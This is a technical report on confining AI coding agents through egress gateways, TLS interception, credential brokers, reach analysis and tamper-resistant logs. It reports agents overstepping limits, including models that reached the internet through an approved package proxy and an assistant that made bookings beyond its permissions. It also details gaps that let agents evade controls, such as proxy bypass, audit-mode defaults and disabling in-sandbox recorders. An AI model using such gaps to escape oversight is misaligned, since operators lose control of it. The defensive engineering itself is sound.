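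The owner of a domain chooses the addresses in its DNS records, so an approved name could point to a machine inside the company's network. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, guards against this with a second check, described in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. After the policy has approved a name, the proxy itself looks up the address and rejects it if it is private, unless the operator has declared the host by its exact name or listed its address range. It always rejects loopback addresses and the range that contains the cloud metadata service.

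The gateway can read the server name in the ClientHello to tell apart sites that share an address. But the program writes that name, and nothing in the message proves it is correct. Campling and colleagues note that the name can differ from the real destination, particularly in traffic between machines, so operators treat it as provisional and compare it with DNS data, the server's certificate and the reputation of the address.

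The server name is also becoming harder to read. Filters for TLS 1.2 relied largely on the server's certificate, which crossed the network unencrypted. TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate, and filters began to rely on the server name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), a proposed internet standard, defines a way to encrypt the name too. A hosting provider publishes a public key, usually in DNS. The program encrypts its real ClientHello with this key and puts the result inside an outer ClientHello that names only the provider. The provider decrypts the inner message and connects the program to the right site. An observer learns which provider the program is contacting but not which of the provider's sites.

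This is a worse problem for a blocklist than for an allowlist. A gateway that permits only listed names refuses the connection unless the provider's general name, which appears in the outer message, is on the list. This is safe, but it also blocks connections to approved sites that use the new standard.

Two remedies suit a contained agent well, and Campling and colleagues list both. The operator can have the controlled resolver remove the keys from its DNS answers, so that programs fall back to an ordinary ClientHello, or can require an explicit proxy. The explicit proxy is more reliable because the program sends it the hostname before TLS begins, so the gateway doesn't depend on the ClientHello. Removing the keys helps only with programs that get them from DNS, and Rescorla and colleagues allow other sources, such as a key built into the program. The document by Campling and colleagues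 is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without formal standing, and two of its five authors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products. Their claim that the standard hampers schools and public networks is disputed, but the dispute matters little here because the operator of an agent's sandbox controls both the resolver and the programs.

### Opening the encryption

The gateway has to decrypt the connection to read the method, path and body. A server normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and a program accepts the certificate only if that authority is in its trust store, the list of authorities it trusts. For TLS interception, the operator creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the trust stores in the sandbox. When the agent's program connects to GitHub, the gateway answers in GitHub's place with a certificate for api.github.com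 signed by the operator's authority. The gateway decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to GitHub over a second encrypted connection. It has to verify GitHub's own certificate on that connection, because the agent's program no longer can.

Interception also solves the problem of the unproven server name. OpenShell requires the host named inside the decrypted request to match the destination of the connection. By default, it does this even for hosts where the operator has set no rules on methods or paths.

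Programs in a sandbox don't all use the same trust store. NVIDIA lists six environment variables through which OpenShell passes its certificate authority to programs, including separate ones for curl, Git, Node.js and Python's Requests library. A program that reads none of them rejects the gateway's certificate and fails to connect. This is inconvenient but safe, whereas a program that ignores the proxy variable discussed earlier may bypass the proxy and connect directly.

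Other programs cannot work with interception. Some accept only a certificate that their developers built in. Some servers also require a certificate from the client, and the gateway doesn't have the client's private key. Databases often use non-HTTP protocols that the gateway may be unable to parse. For these cases, OpenShell lets operators switch off decryption for a host, and the proxy then relays the encrypted data without reading it. The operator can then enforce only rules about the destination and the calling program for that host, so an engineer who uses this setting just to clear an error message loses every rule about methods and paths there.

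Inspecting requests reduces privacy because the gateway handles everything in readable form, including access tokens, source code, customer details and the agent's calls to its model. Anyone who takes over the gateway can read all of it. Anyone who steals the key to the operator's certificate authority can produce a convincing certificate for any site. OpenShell limits this risk by creating a new authority for each sandbox at startup, so a stolen key works only against the programs in one sandbox. The risk would be much larger if a company reused the authority it had installed on its employees' laptops.

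Interception mostly exposes the software company's own traffic, but it is more intrusive if an agent handles an employee's personal mail or medical claims. Operators can exempt sensitive hosts from decryption only if they know the hosts' names. Campling and colleagues warn that proxies that can no longer read server names may decrypt more connections than before, so hiding those names to protect privacy could instead reduce it.

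### Rules by program, method and path

When the contents of a request are readable, the operator can write much narrower rules. OpenShell denies every connection unless a policy entry matches the host, the port and the program making the call. For web services, the entry can also restrict HTTP methods, paths and query parameters.

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* includes a policy that lets an agent read anything its token allows through GitHub's API and write anything in one repository, but only create and edit issues in a second. If the library's repository is the second one, the agent can file the bug report, but an attempt to change the library's code returns an error describing the violation. Operators can also add deny rules, which override any permission. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, an operator could use them to give an agent broad write access while preventing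 it from approving code changes or altering branch protection.

For some services, a request's method and path reveal little about what it does. Clients using the query language GraphQL send reads, writes and deletions to a single path and put the operation in the body. OpenShell parses these bodies and checks each operation by its type and the fields it touches. A write passes only if every field is on the allowlist, and one forbidden operation blocks the whole batch it belongs to. Some clients send only the hash of a stored query. The proxy cannot determine from the hash what the query does, so by default it refuses any such query that the operator has not already registered.

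By default, however, rules on methods and paths don't block anything. NVIDIA states that their default mode is "audit," in which the proxy logs a violation and forwards the request anyway. One sample policy in the schema reference is supposed to give agents read-only access to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, but it doesn't set the mode. Under the documented default, the proxy would log an agent's attempt to publish a package there and let it through. NVIDIA sensibly advises operators to begin in audit mode and switch to enforcement after checking the rules, but this relies on the operator remembering to switch.

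The rule about the calling program can, for example, allow GitHub's command-line tool to reach GitHub while blocking a script that the agent has just written. OpenShell identifies a program by its file and records the file's SHA-256 hash the first time it detects the program running. If the hash later changes, the proxy denies the connection. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026), a product page for NemoClaw, describes this as verifying the program by its hash. As the security documentation describes it, the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since its first use. The supply chain checks must establish whether the operator approved the file.

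Program rules can also allow more connections than they appear to. A connection qualifies if the listed program made it or started the program that did, directly or through others. The GitHub policy lists the agent's own executable, so any script the agent starts would also qualify. An operator who wants to exclude those scripts should list only the specific tool that needs the connection. An interpreter such as Python is also a poor choice, because it runs whatever code the agent gives it.

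When an agent requests an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve it. The approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a host approved for one download remains open for the rest of the agent's work. When a policy change withdraws a permission, OpenShell applies the change to the next web request but doesn't interrupt streams it is already relaying without inspection.

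NVIDIA's marketing page *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) calls OpenShell the best tool for the purpose and suggests allowing GET requests, which fetch data, while blocking the POST and PUT requests that could carry data out. But a GET request also sends its path and parameters to the server, so this restriction limits the ways data can leave without eliminating them. NVIDIA's security documentation states the risk more openly, describing every allowed endpoint as a possible route for data to leave, but neither page reports a test.

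A much simpler arrangement may be enough for a small deployment. A blog post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, describes a gateway made from NGINX, a common web server and proxy, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Firewall rules drop all outgoing traffic except what goes through NGINX, which permits two domains and emits a record of every request. The author tried it with the OpenClaw agent on a single-node cluster. The sample rules restrict domains but not methods, paths or programs. The post gives no performance figures and acknowledges that restricting where an agent communicates doesn't make its decisions correct or safe. The gateway's main attraction is that many companies already run both components and know how to maintain them.

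### Fixed rules and a model's judgment

All of these rules are deterministic, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. An engineer can read the policy to see what it permits. Podala Narasimha extends the approach to tool calls. The gateway sends a policy engine the identities of the agent and the user, the tool, its arguments and session details, and the engine applies written rules to them. For example, an agent may read data in its own part of the cluster and propose changes to approved repositories, but a person must approve a restart in production. This works well for arguments with a limited range of values, such as a number of copies or the name of a repository. A bug report is free text, so there is no practical way to list in advance every text that should pass.

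A semantic check gives that judgment to a language model. In Tran and colleagues' sidecar design, a classifier first sorts requests by type of action, sensitivity of the resource and level of risk. Clear cases go to an engine that applies fixed rules, such as access lists and rate limits. The others go to a semantic engine, which decides based on the sensitivity of the data, the agent's role, the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. This saves money and time because most requests don't need the semantic engine.

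Routing requests by risk also makes the classifier a weak point. If opening an issue counts as a low-risk action, the bug report goes to the fixed rules and the semantic engine never reads it. Tran and colleagues list accurate risk classification as an open problem. Sending each request to only one engine also means that a misled semantic engine can approve what a fixed rule would have refused. Running the two in sequence avoids this. The fixed rules decide first, and the semantic engine may only refuse, redact or escalate what they have allowed. At worst, a misled semantic engine then lets through a request that the fixed rules permit.

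Tran and colleagues also want to turn some of the judgment back into fixed rules. If data had labels for properties such as the type of information and the person it concerns, a simple function could compare each transfer with written norms and always give the same answer for the same transfer. An agent would then have narrow permissions for each task that specify what type of data it may send, to whom and for what purpose.

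### An approved request that carries too much

Suppose the bug report also contains the name and home address of the customer who reported the crash. The request's network address, domain name, server name, program, method and path are all on the allowlist. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web services do not examine the request body, so the report goes through and the customer's name and home address appear on the library's public issue list.

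The company could add fixed rules for the body. A size limit would stop the agent from pasting in the entire source code, but not a home address, which is shorter than the error message. Searching for patterns works for payment card numbers and many types of access key because they have recognizable formats, which addresses and names lack. A pattern loose enough to catch most addresses and names would also catch file paths and test data, and a list of customers' surnames would block any report containing the word "Page" or "Field."

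The company could label everything from the ticket system as customer data and forbid such data on public sites, but enforcing this rule safely would block most bug reports. The agent's model reads the ticket, the code and the error message together and writes new text, and there is no way to determine from outside the model which words came from which source. The gateway would therefore have to treat everything the agent writes after reading a ticket as customer data, and refuse every bug report that began with a customer's complaint, as most do.

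A semantic check does better on this example. A model that receives the report, the task and the fact that the site is public has a good chance of detecting that a home address does not belong in the report. It can then remove the address and let the rest through. Ten lines of the company's own code would be harder to judge. Maintainers often need a short example that reproduces the fault, so the right answer depends on how sensitive those lines are, and the model may lack that information. The model may also give different verdicts on identical requests, and an instruction injected into the ticket could mislead it too.

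Calls to the agent's own model are harder still. Podala Narasimha counts them as a remaining risk because the allowlist has to include the model's address, and each call sends everything in the agent's context. If an outside company runs the model, it receives customer data in the normal course of work, and a filter that removed the data might also remove what the agent needs. The paper relies on contracts, rules about where data may be stored, and tools that strip personal details before the agent receives them. For the bug report, stripping those details is probably better than any filter on outgoing requests, because an agent that fixes crashes rarely needs the customer's address and can't publish it if the ticket tool leaves it out.

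There is little evidence on how these checks perform. Neither NVIDIA's pages nor the other designs give figures for delay or for legitimate requests refused. The closest measurement is the Boundary-Bench result reported earlier, but it covers a policy restricting destinations, not content. Fixed rules should add little delay, since they compare a few short strings. A semantic check adds at least one model call, which could take longer than the request it examines.

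An operator can collect the missing numbers before turning on enforcement. In audit mode, the gateway records each request it would have refused, and engineers can sort a sample into real violations and legitimate work. They can also time the semantic check on these requests and repeat it to see how often the verdict changes. Audit mode lets violations through, so the trial should use invented customers and an agent whose credentials can do no damage.

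## Keeping credentials from the agent and limiting what permitted services can reach

To post its bug report, the coding agent needs an access token that identifies the company's account to GitHub. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) says operators usually put such secrets in an environment variable or a file that the agent's programs can read. The token is a bearer secret, which means anyone with a copy can use it. If a manipulated agent pastes it into a ticket comment, a reader can use it from any computer, and those requests bypass the gateway and its rules on methods and paths. GitHub can't stop the reader either, because a service that receives a static key can't distinguish the intended agent from an intruder (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

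Copies of secrets also accumulate. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, in agents' workspaces and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds the secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never has them. In the running example, the broker is part of the gateway, and the bug report goes through these steps:

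1. The operator stores the GitHub token with the broker and gives the sandbox a placeholder, a name that is worthless anywhere else.
2. The agent's program sends the bug report with the placeholder where the token belongs.
3. The gateway decrypts the request and checks it against the policy. If it refuses the request, the token never leaves the broker.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker confirms that this token belongs with this destination, replaces the placeholder with it, and sends the request to GitHub.
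5. The broker removes any copy of the token from GitHub's reply and passes the rest to the agent.

Docker uses this method in its local sandboxes for agents, where a proxy on the host identifies the service and overwrites the header that carries the credential. Anthropic suggests a similar proxy for high-security deployments of Claude Code. Because the proxy has to change the request, it cannot supply credentials for hosts that the operator has exempted from decryption.

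If a firewall rule disappears during an upgrade and the agent connects directly to GitHub, it has only the placeholder, which GitHub rejects as an invalid credential. Without the broker, the agent could use the real token for everything it permits, and the gateway would have no record of it. Even with the broker, an agent that bypasses the gateway can still send out the source code in its sandbox and use any service that requires no credential.

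Jin and colleagues restrict the use of each secret further. Their agent asks the broker for a handle, which works only in one session and expires after a limited time or number of calls. The handle is also valid only for a stated method, host and path. The broker checks the request body against a template. It also rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, so the agent can't substitute a token it found elsewhere.

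Hiding a key from an agent achieves little if the agent can still use it for any purpose. SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, has a forwarding feature that lets a program log in with a key it can't read. An agent with access to that feature could log in to every machine that accepts the key. In CapSeal, the broker runs the command itself, and only if the machine, user and command match what the operator approved, so scripts that depend on forwarding have to change.

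Jin and colleagues tested their prototype, CapSeal, with scripted prompts that asked for the secret. CapSeal never revealed it, while the two comparison systems, which gave the agent direct access to a web service's key, revealed the key in every trial. The tests provide little evidence about whether CapSeal prevents misuse of a hidden secret, because none of the three systems made an unauthorized request for the broker to block. CapSeal added a median delay of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, both sent to local test servers.

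*Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a second container in the agent's pod. The two containers share a network namespace, so a network policy that lets the broker reach GitHub also lets the agent connect there directly. They also share a kernel, so an agent that escaped its container might read the broker's secrets. Running the broker on a separate machine avoids both problems but still gathers many valuable secrets in one place. Jin and colleagues don't claim to protect those secrets from an intruder with root access to the broker's machine.

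### The three mitigations in aiAuthZ

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, includes a broker in a larger gateway for tool calls. The gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. It verifies which user sent the latest message and whether that user may perform the requested action, and it returns a verdict before the tool runs. The gateway controls only the calls that reach it, however. In trials with two agent products that kept their own built-in tools, the model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala ranks three mitigations from weakest to strongest:

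1. A conformance check scans the agent's configuration files and reports an error if built-in shell, file or web tools overlap with the gateway's. It detects a mistake but blocks nothing.
2. An egress-locked deployment puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. A built-in tool can still run, but it can't reach anything outside.
3. The credential broker keeps all secrets on the gateway, so a tool that gets around the other controls has no secret to use.

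The ranking makes sense for services that require a credential, but it is less convincing for the company's source code, which is already in the sandbox and could leave by any open route without a password. The egress lock is the stronger control for source code, so an operator should have both controls. To have aiAuthZ insert secrets, the operator also has to turn on an optional component that forwards permitted calls, because by default aiAuthZ only returns verdicts and has no request to insert a secret into.

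The software's 58 automated tests all pass. They cover message signatures, protection against replayed messages, session binding, policy evaluation, the audit log, data erasure, receipts, and the MCP and egress interfaces. Kodathala does not list the broker among the parts tested. Such tests check whether the code gives the results the developer expected on chosen inputs. They can catch programming errors, but they provide no evidence that the software would withstand an adversary looking for something the developer overlooked.

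A separate experiment gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, but the gateway blocked every dangerous call that any model made. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy denying certain tools will obviously deny them, and considers the useful result that the outcome didn't depend on the model. The attacks targeted the models' judgment, and the paper reports no experiment in which an attacker tried to defeat the egress lock or extract a secret from the broker.

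### Identifying the program and the person

The broker has to identify the program making a request before it can apply the right policy. Workload identity derives the program's identity from the infrastructure that runs it, so the agent doesn't need a password for the broker, which would be another bearer secret in the sandbox.

SPIFFE, an open standard that predates agentic AI according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), defines short-lived identity documents for this purpose. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains how SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, issues them. A SPIRE component on each host first proves to a central server which host it is on. When a program requests an identity, the component queries the operating system or Kubernetes to find out what the program is and how it was scheduled, so the program never needs a password. HashiCorp Vault, a store for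 secrets, has accepted these documents directly since version 1.21, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A broker can therefore fetch secrets from Vault without keeping a password.

Podala Narasimha gives every agent and every class of tool server a separate identity, so the cloud provider's logs show which one acted. But an identity doesn't establish what an agent is allowed to do, and a manipulated agent keeps the same identity. SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025), so it is hard to use across organizations. It suits the connection between the sandbox and the company's gateway. An outside service that doesn't recognize the company's identities needs its own token, which the broker can hold.

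An operator may also need to trace a request to a person. In Kodathala's design, each user signs every message, and a tool call must cite the latest verified message. In nine case studies of agent failures, the full design blocked the harmful action every time, while a version with only rules on tool arguments blocked it in four. In the other five, someone impersonated the agent's owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use. The signature doesn't help against a malicious ticket that the agent reads while working for an authorized employee, because the resulting calls have that employee's authority.

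### Tokens the receiving service can check

Where the service supports it, the broker could obtain a new token for each task instead of storing a permanent GitHub key. The token for the bug report might expire after ten minutes and only allow creating issues in one repository. It should also specify its audience, the service that may accept it. A thief could then do little with a stolen copy, and only for a short time. A proof-of-possession token is even harder to misuse, because the caller must also prove that it has a matching private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping these private keys in hardware, with a different key for each service.

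All of this depends on the receiving service checking that each token was issued for it. If the ticket tool server accepts any token the company has signed, an intruder who steals tokens from the staff calendar can use them to read tickets. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires tool servers to reject tokens issued for other services. It also requires a tool server that connects to another service to obtain a separate token for that connection rather than pass on the one it received.

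Not every tool server follows these rules. An earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional. It called for tool servers that communicate through a local program's input and output to take their credentials from the environment. If such a server runs in the agent's sandbox, the agent may be able to read those credentials, so the company should run its tool servers outside the sandbox.

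The service also has to check each operation, even when the caller is genuine. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report that an AI assistant had reserved gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. A booking system that checked what each caller was allowed to do should have refused both actions.

When a request passes through several services, the last one may have no record of who started it. The ticket database, for instance, receives a connection from the tool server but no direct evidence of which agent or employee is behind it. Podala Narasimha's gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so that later services can check and record both. There is little research on such chains. Rashidi found two papers on identity and credential delegation, one of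 which shows formally that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

### Calculating transitive reach

The broker and the tokens limit what the agent can do at the services it contacts, but those services have their own network connections, which the agent's allowlist doesn't show.

To account for services the agent can reach indirectly, the company can draw a graph with a node for each program or service and an arrow from one node to another if the first can send requests to the second. The agent's transitive reach is the set of all nodes reachable from the agent by following the arrows. The company can find this set by starting with the services the agent may contact, adding every node that those services can contact, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

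Suppose the gateway permits three services, leaving aside GitHub: the language model's server, the ticket tool server and the package mirror. The model's server contacts nothing else, and the ticket tool server contacts the ticket database. The mirror can contact any address on the internet, because an engineer once needed a package from an unusual site. The allowlist has three entries, but the transitive reach includes the three services, the database and every host on the internet.

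The company then restricts the mirror to the two registries that supply almost all its packages. A stricter version gives the mirror no outbound access, and a separate job downloads packages the company has chosen and copies them to the mirror. The arrow runs from the job to the mirror, so following arrows from the agent never leads to the job.

| Mirror's outbound access | Internal nodes the agent can reach | Outside nodes the agent can reach |
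|---|---|---|
| Any internet address | 4 | Every host on the internet |
| Two named registries | 4 | 2 |
| None, with a separate download job | 4 | 0 |

The agent's own allowlist is the same in all three cases, so a review of that list alone would not reveal the difference.

Transitive reach describes the worst case. An arrow shows that one service can send requests to another, but a well-built mirror won't send arbitrary requests for the agent. The agent could affect everything in the set only if each service along the way relayed the agent's requests or came under its control. The calculation also stops at the two registries, on the assumption that they don't forward requests for their clients. The gateway isn't in the graph because it enforces the connections that the arrows show. If someone took it over, the set would grow to include everything the gateway can contact.

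OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models in an internal evaluation, which were allowed to contact only an internal package proxy, had used it to reach the internet and Hugging Face's systems.

### Securing a permitted service

For each service the agent may contact, the company can limit the requests the agent can make to it, remove some of the service's connections to other systems, monitor the rest, and make the service harder to take over.

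The coding agent needs to search the mirror and download packages, but it doesn't need to upload packages, change where the mirror gets them or open the administration page. The gateway can block these requests, and the agent's account on the mirror should be read-only so that the mirror rejects them too. If several agents share the mirror, read-only access also prevents them from leaving files there for one another.

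The rule that limits the mirror to two registries should be enforced by the network around it, because a setting in the mirror's own software would offer no protection once someone controlled that software. After the July incident, OpenAI added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new outbound paths. It also barred high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. Other research workloads can have pages fetched live only after case-by-case approval. The stricter arrangement slows work, because an agent that needs a new library has to wait until someone adds it.

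A mirror that is permitted to contact only two registries has very regular traffic, so an attempt to contact a third destination is worth an alert even if the firewall blocks it. Traffic to the two registries should be monitored too, since an intruder could try to send data over a permitted connection. OpenAI checks approved connections for signs of intrusion, data exfiltration and unusual volume.

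Companies may be slow to update internal services because only employees can reach them. An agent removes that protection, since text in a stranger's ticket can influence what the agent sends to the mirror. The Australian Signals Directorate warns providers of online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale." The company should patch the mirror as quickly as its public website and switch off features it doesn't use. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to regularly test its research environments, including supporting services. Packages in a hardened mirror may still be untrustworthy, depending on their provenance.

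### Applying the same measures to tool servers

To post a comment, the agent sends a request to the ticket tool server, which opens its own connection to the ticket system. The sandbox's firewall rules don't apply to this second connection because the agent doesn't send its packets. GitHub lists this gap among the limitations of its Copilot agent's firewall, which covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers.

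Suppose an update to the ticket tool server adds link previews, so the server now fetches any web address in a ticket to show the page's title. If the server has unrestricted egress, the agent can again reach the whole internet through this feature, even though the mirror still has only two destinations. Under default deny, with the ticket system as the only permitted destination, the previews would fail, and the company could then decide whether it wants them.

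Each tool server should therefore have its own isolated environment, egress rules and workload identity, and should offer only the operations the agent needs. Its credentials should also be limited, because tool servers often have more authority than the people they act for. If the ticket tool server logs in as an administrator, an employee who may see only one customer's tickets could obtain another's by asking the agent. The server would then be a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The ticket system can refuse such a request if the server instead uses a token that names the employee and has only that employee's rights. Podala Narasimha applies this principle to the Kubernetes API server, which checks a request against the human user's permissions.

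The company should recalculate the agent's transitive reach whenever it adds a tool or changes a network rule. A script can derive most of the connections from existing firewall rules and network policies. For services run by other companies, someone has to read the documentation and ask the supplier what the service contacts on a customer's behalf.

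## Recording what the agent does, outside its control

The software company's agent is allowed to comment on tickets, so it can post a wrong comment, or one that follows instructions in a malicious ticket, without breaking any rule at the gateway. To find the comment later and learn what caused it, the company needs a record that the agent could not alter. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple log file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and that malicious tools can overwrite it.

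### Four places to record an action

The agent framework is the program that builds the model's prompts and carries out the tool calls the model chooses. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalog of patterns for agent software, includes a design that wraps each function in code that records an entry before the call, after it and on any error. The framework is also the best place to record the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved text influenced its decisions. These entries help to explain an action, but they are the model's own account and may be wrong. The framework often runs inside the sandbox, where the agent's code might alter the framework itself.

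The gateway records every request on the sanctioned path and its own decision on each, and the agent cannot change these records. The gateway cannot record bypasses or activity inside the sandbox, such as editing a file.

The kernel handles each program start and network connection, and Linux has two tools for recording them there. The Linux Audit Framework logs system calls according to rules that the operator sets, and eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel to trace events as they happen. Either can record both kinds of event, including attempted connections that avoid the gateway. But a list of system calls doesn't show much about why they were made. *AgentSight* (2025) therefore also uses eBPF to capture the content of encrypted connections, so that an engineer can compare what the agent asked for with what its programs did. *Right to History* (2026) designs an audit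 system for agents on personal computers and suggests using kernel traces to check the actions that an agent declares.

Stronger sandboxes make kernel recording harder because most of the agent's system calls never reach the host's kernel when the agent runs under gVisor or in a microVM. The operator then has to record them in the sandbox's own kernel, and an agent with root access inside a microVM may be able to switch that recorder off.

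The last recording point is the service that receives the request. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want each service to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The service's log also includes requests that bypassed the gateway.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, stated reasons, tool calls and arguments | Programs that a command starts; anything the agent alters |
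| Gateway | Every request on the sanctioned path, the decision and the policy | Bypasses; work inside the sandbox; reasons |
| Kernel | Programs, files and connections, including attempted bypasses | Purpose; encrypted content, unless the operator captures it separately |
| Receiving service | What took effect, whichever route the request took | Requests that the gateway refused; often the person behind the request |

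The company controls the first three but can't always get the fourth. It owns the ticket tool server, but GitHub decides which of GitHub's records customers may see.

### One comment in four records

Suppose the agent posts a comment with a proposed fix on ticket 4812. The four recording points would produce entries like these:

| Recording point | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | 10:14:07.120 | Trace 7f3a; tool `post_comment`; ticket 4812; full text; stated reason "propose fix for crash" |
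| Kernel | 10:14:07.131 | Process 2291 connected from port 51844 to the gateway and sent 2,310 bytes |
| Gateway | 10:14:07.133 | Trace 7f3a; request 88214; from port 51844; agent `bugfix-3` for employee `m.ito`; `post_comment` on ticket 4812; policy 42; allowed |
| Ticket tool server | 10:14:07.190 | Trace 7f3a; request 88214; comment 90377 created on ticket 4812 |

The trace identifier, 7f3a, links three of the entries. The framework creates it when the task begins and sends it with each request, and the gateway and the tool server copy it into their records. The kernel's entry lacks the identifier because the identifier was encrypted inside the request, but an investigator can match that entry to the gateway's by port and time.

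Kühlewind and Birkholz build their architecture on such an identifier. Each record also identifies the event that led to it, so an auditor can follow an employee's instruction through the agent, and any agents it enlisted, to the final result. They propose carrying this information in web request headers or in the access token. Existing headers for tracing requests could serve as a basis, but they lack fields for identity, delegation and the permissions in force.

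A header is the weaker choice if the agent writes it, because a manipulated agent could send the identifier of someone else's task. The gateway should check that the identifier belongs to the sandbox that sent it. This check is unnecessary if the identifier is inside a signed token, because any change would invalidate the signature.

### What an entry should contain

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the log from whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. In the paper's example, a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data scores well on the first measure but poorly on the second. The sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* has the same weakness. Before each call, it logs the time, session, function name and phase, but not the arguments, although the pattern's goals include logging parameters.

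An overseer who wants to judge the ticket comment needs at least these fields:

| Field | Value for the comment | What the overseer can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07.133 UTC | When it happened |
| Agent identity and version | `bugfix-3`, version 2.1.0 | Which program acted |
| User identity | `m.ito` | On whose authority it acted |
| Tool and arguments | `post_comment`, ticket 4812, the text | What the agent asked for |
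| Policy version | 42 | Which rules applied at that moment |
| Decision | Allowed | Whether the gateway let the request through |
| Result | Comment 90377 created | Whether the action took effect |

The policy version is easy to forget. If the log omits it and the company tightens its rules on Tuesday, an investigator who reviews Monday's comment on Friday would judge it by rules that did not exist on Monday. The company also has to keep its old policies, because the version number 42 is useless without the text it refers to.

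The log should include more than requests. Pirch and colleagues also list incoming messages, permission checks, new skills (add-on instructions and code), access to credentials and changes to the agent's memory. A changed memory or a new skill may explain an action the agent takes weeks later. Refused requests are worth recording too, since a series of them can be an early sign of manipulation.

### Secrets and personal data

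A log with all these fields is itself a tempting target for attackers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that it may contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved, and details from access tokens.

The credential broker makes it easy to keep tokens out of the log, because the gateway can write its entry before the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token. Secrets that the agent has found elsewhere and pasted into a comment are harder to catch, although pattern searches will find some.

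Personal data pose a harder problem, because the arguments an investigator needs may include a customer's address. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) replaces the arguments and replies with their SHA-256 hashes. An auditor can check the original text against the hashes but can't tell from the log alone what the agent wrote. Hashing also protects short, predictable values poorly, since anyone can hash a list of likely ticket numbers or surnames and look for a match.

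Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting the hash in the record and keeping the content elsewhere under separate controls. This seems better for the software company. Most staff could read the log without seeing customers' details, and an investigator could obtain the content of one entry for a stated reason. If a customer has the right to have data erased, the company can delete the content and leave the entry in place. If the company adds a long random value to the content before hashing it, and deletes that value along with the content, nobody can guess the content from the remaining hash.

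*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also lists encryption of selected fields, access limited to certain purposes, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. The noise is acceptable in a published count of refused requests but not in an investigation of one comment.

Trace identifiers also disclose information. An outside service that receives them can estimate the size of a workflow and learn who took part from the accompanying list. When the agent sends its bug report to GitHub, the gateway can replace the identifier with a random one and keep a record of which original it replaced.

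### Separating the agent, the recorder and the log's administrators

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a cybersecurity center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. An administrator can threaten the log as much as the agent can, so the company should divide the permissions three ways.

The agent has no account on the log store and no network route to it. Only the gateway and the other recorders log its actions. The agent still writes the comments and arguments they log, so the recorders should store these as clearly delimited values. Otherwise, a line break in a comment could make the rest of the text look like a separate entry.

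The recorder's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the gateway could write false entries from then on, but couldn't remove the earlier ones that show how the intrusion began.

Different people administer the agent and the log store, and neither group has control over the other's system. In a small company where the same two engineers do everything, the store can go in a separate cloud account whose master credentials belong to a director or an outside firm. Changes to the gateway's logging settings should require a second person's approval, because an engineer who can turn off recording can hide activity without deleting any logs.

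*AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft specification for agent logs, applies the same principle to signatures by having the platform that operates the log sign the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own history. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise keep the store separate from the agent because, they argue, an agent that records itself can't give a third party convincing proof. They also allow an agent's host to record it, or each agent's operator to run a store, but acknowledge that both arrangements require more trust in the operator. Separation of duties fails if everyone involved colludes, and they don't claim that their architecture solves this.

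### Write-once storage

File permissions offer some protection against deletion. Pirch and colleagues mention Linux's append-only attribute, which lets programs add to a file but not overwrite it. However, an administrator with full root rights can remove the attribute, edit the file and set it again.

Write-once storage removes that option for a fixed period. The recorder saves a batch of entries as an object, and the storage service applies a retention lock. Until the lock expires, the service rejects any request to overwrite or delete the object. Cloud providers commonly offer a lenient lock, which accounts with a special permission can lift, and a strict one, which even the customer's most powerful account can't shorten. Only the strict lock protects the log from the company's own administrators.

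Even a strict lock has limits:

- It protects entries only once they are in storage. If the gateway uploads a batch every minute, up to a minute of entries is at risk on the gateway.
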